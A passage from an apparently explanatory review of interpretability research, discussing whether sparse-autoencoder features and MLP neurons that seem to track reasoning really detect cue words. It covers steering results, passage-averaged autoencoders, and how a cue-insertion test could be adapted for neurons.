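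Lin and colleagues also report that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with features that had high values of $H$ raised its accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.6 points, while steering with randomly chosen features raised it by 3.6. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on choosing a feature that seemed to be about reasoning.

Wang and colleagues instead changed the autoencoder, averaging Qwen3.5-9B-Base's activations over a passage before looking for features so that no single word dominated. After they removed the cue words from texts in which the writer abandons one approach and tries another, these features still detected 66 per cent of the cases, while two autoencoders trained on individual tokens detected less than 5 per cent. The detection rate doesn't show how often the features gave false alarms, and changing approach is only one part of reasoning. But the result suggests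 that the model's activations contain information about such changes even when the cue words are missing, although token-level features mostly fail to detect it.

### Applying the result to neurons

A limited search found no study that ran the injection test on MLP neurons. The closest evidence comes from Ait Hou and Hwa, who found that a shared word produces more overlap in neuron activity than a shared meaning does.

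The warning about selection also applies to neurons. If reasoning texts contain "First, I need to" and the other texts don't, a neuron that detects the phrase will get a high score, just as a feature would. Inserting the phrase into ordinary text, and paraphrasing reasoning texts to remove it, would be as useful for checking neurons as for checking features.

The percentages don't apply to ordinary MLP neurons, because an autoencoder's features depend on its own training, which includes a penalty that may favour cue words and that MLP neurons aren't trained with. A feature can also combine the outputs of many neurons, so a feature that detects a phrase doesn't imply that any single neuron does. Likewise, finding no reasoning feature among the 313 doesn't rule out a reasoning neuron.

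The procedure would also need some changes. A word may cause a large negative activation in a gated neuron, which a search for the highest value would miss. Harada and Hamada recorded their personality neurons at the end of a fixed prompt, so words inserted into the questionnaire statement could affect a neuron only if attention carried information about them to that position. Inserting "talkative" into a statement about tidiness would add some actual extraversion, so an extraversion neuron's response to it would not be a mistake.
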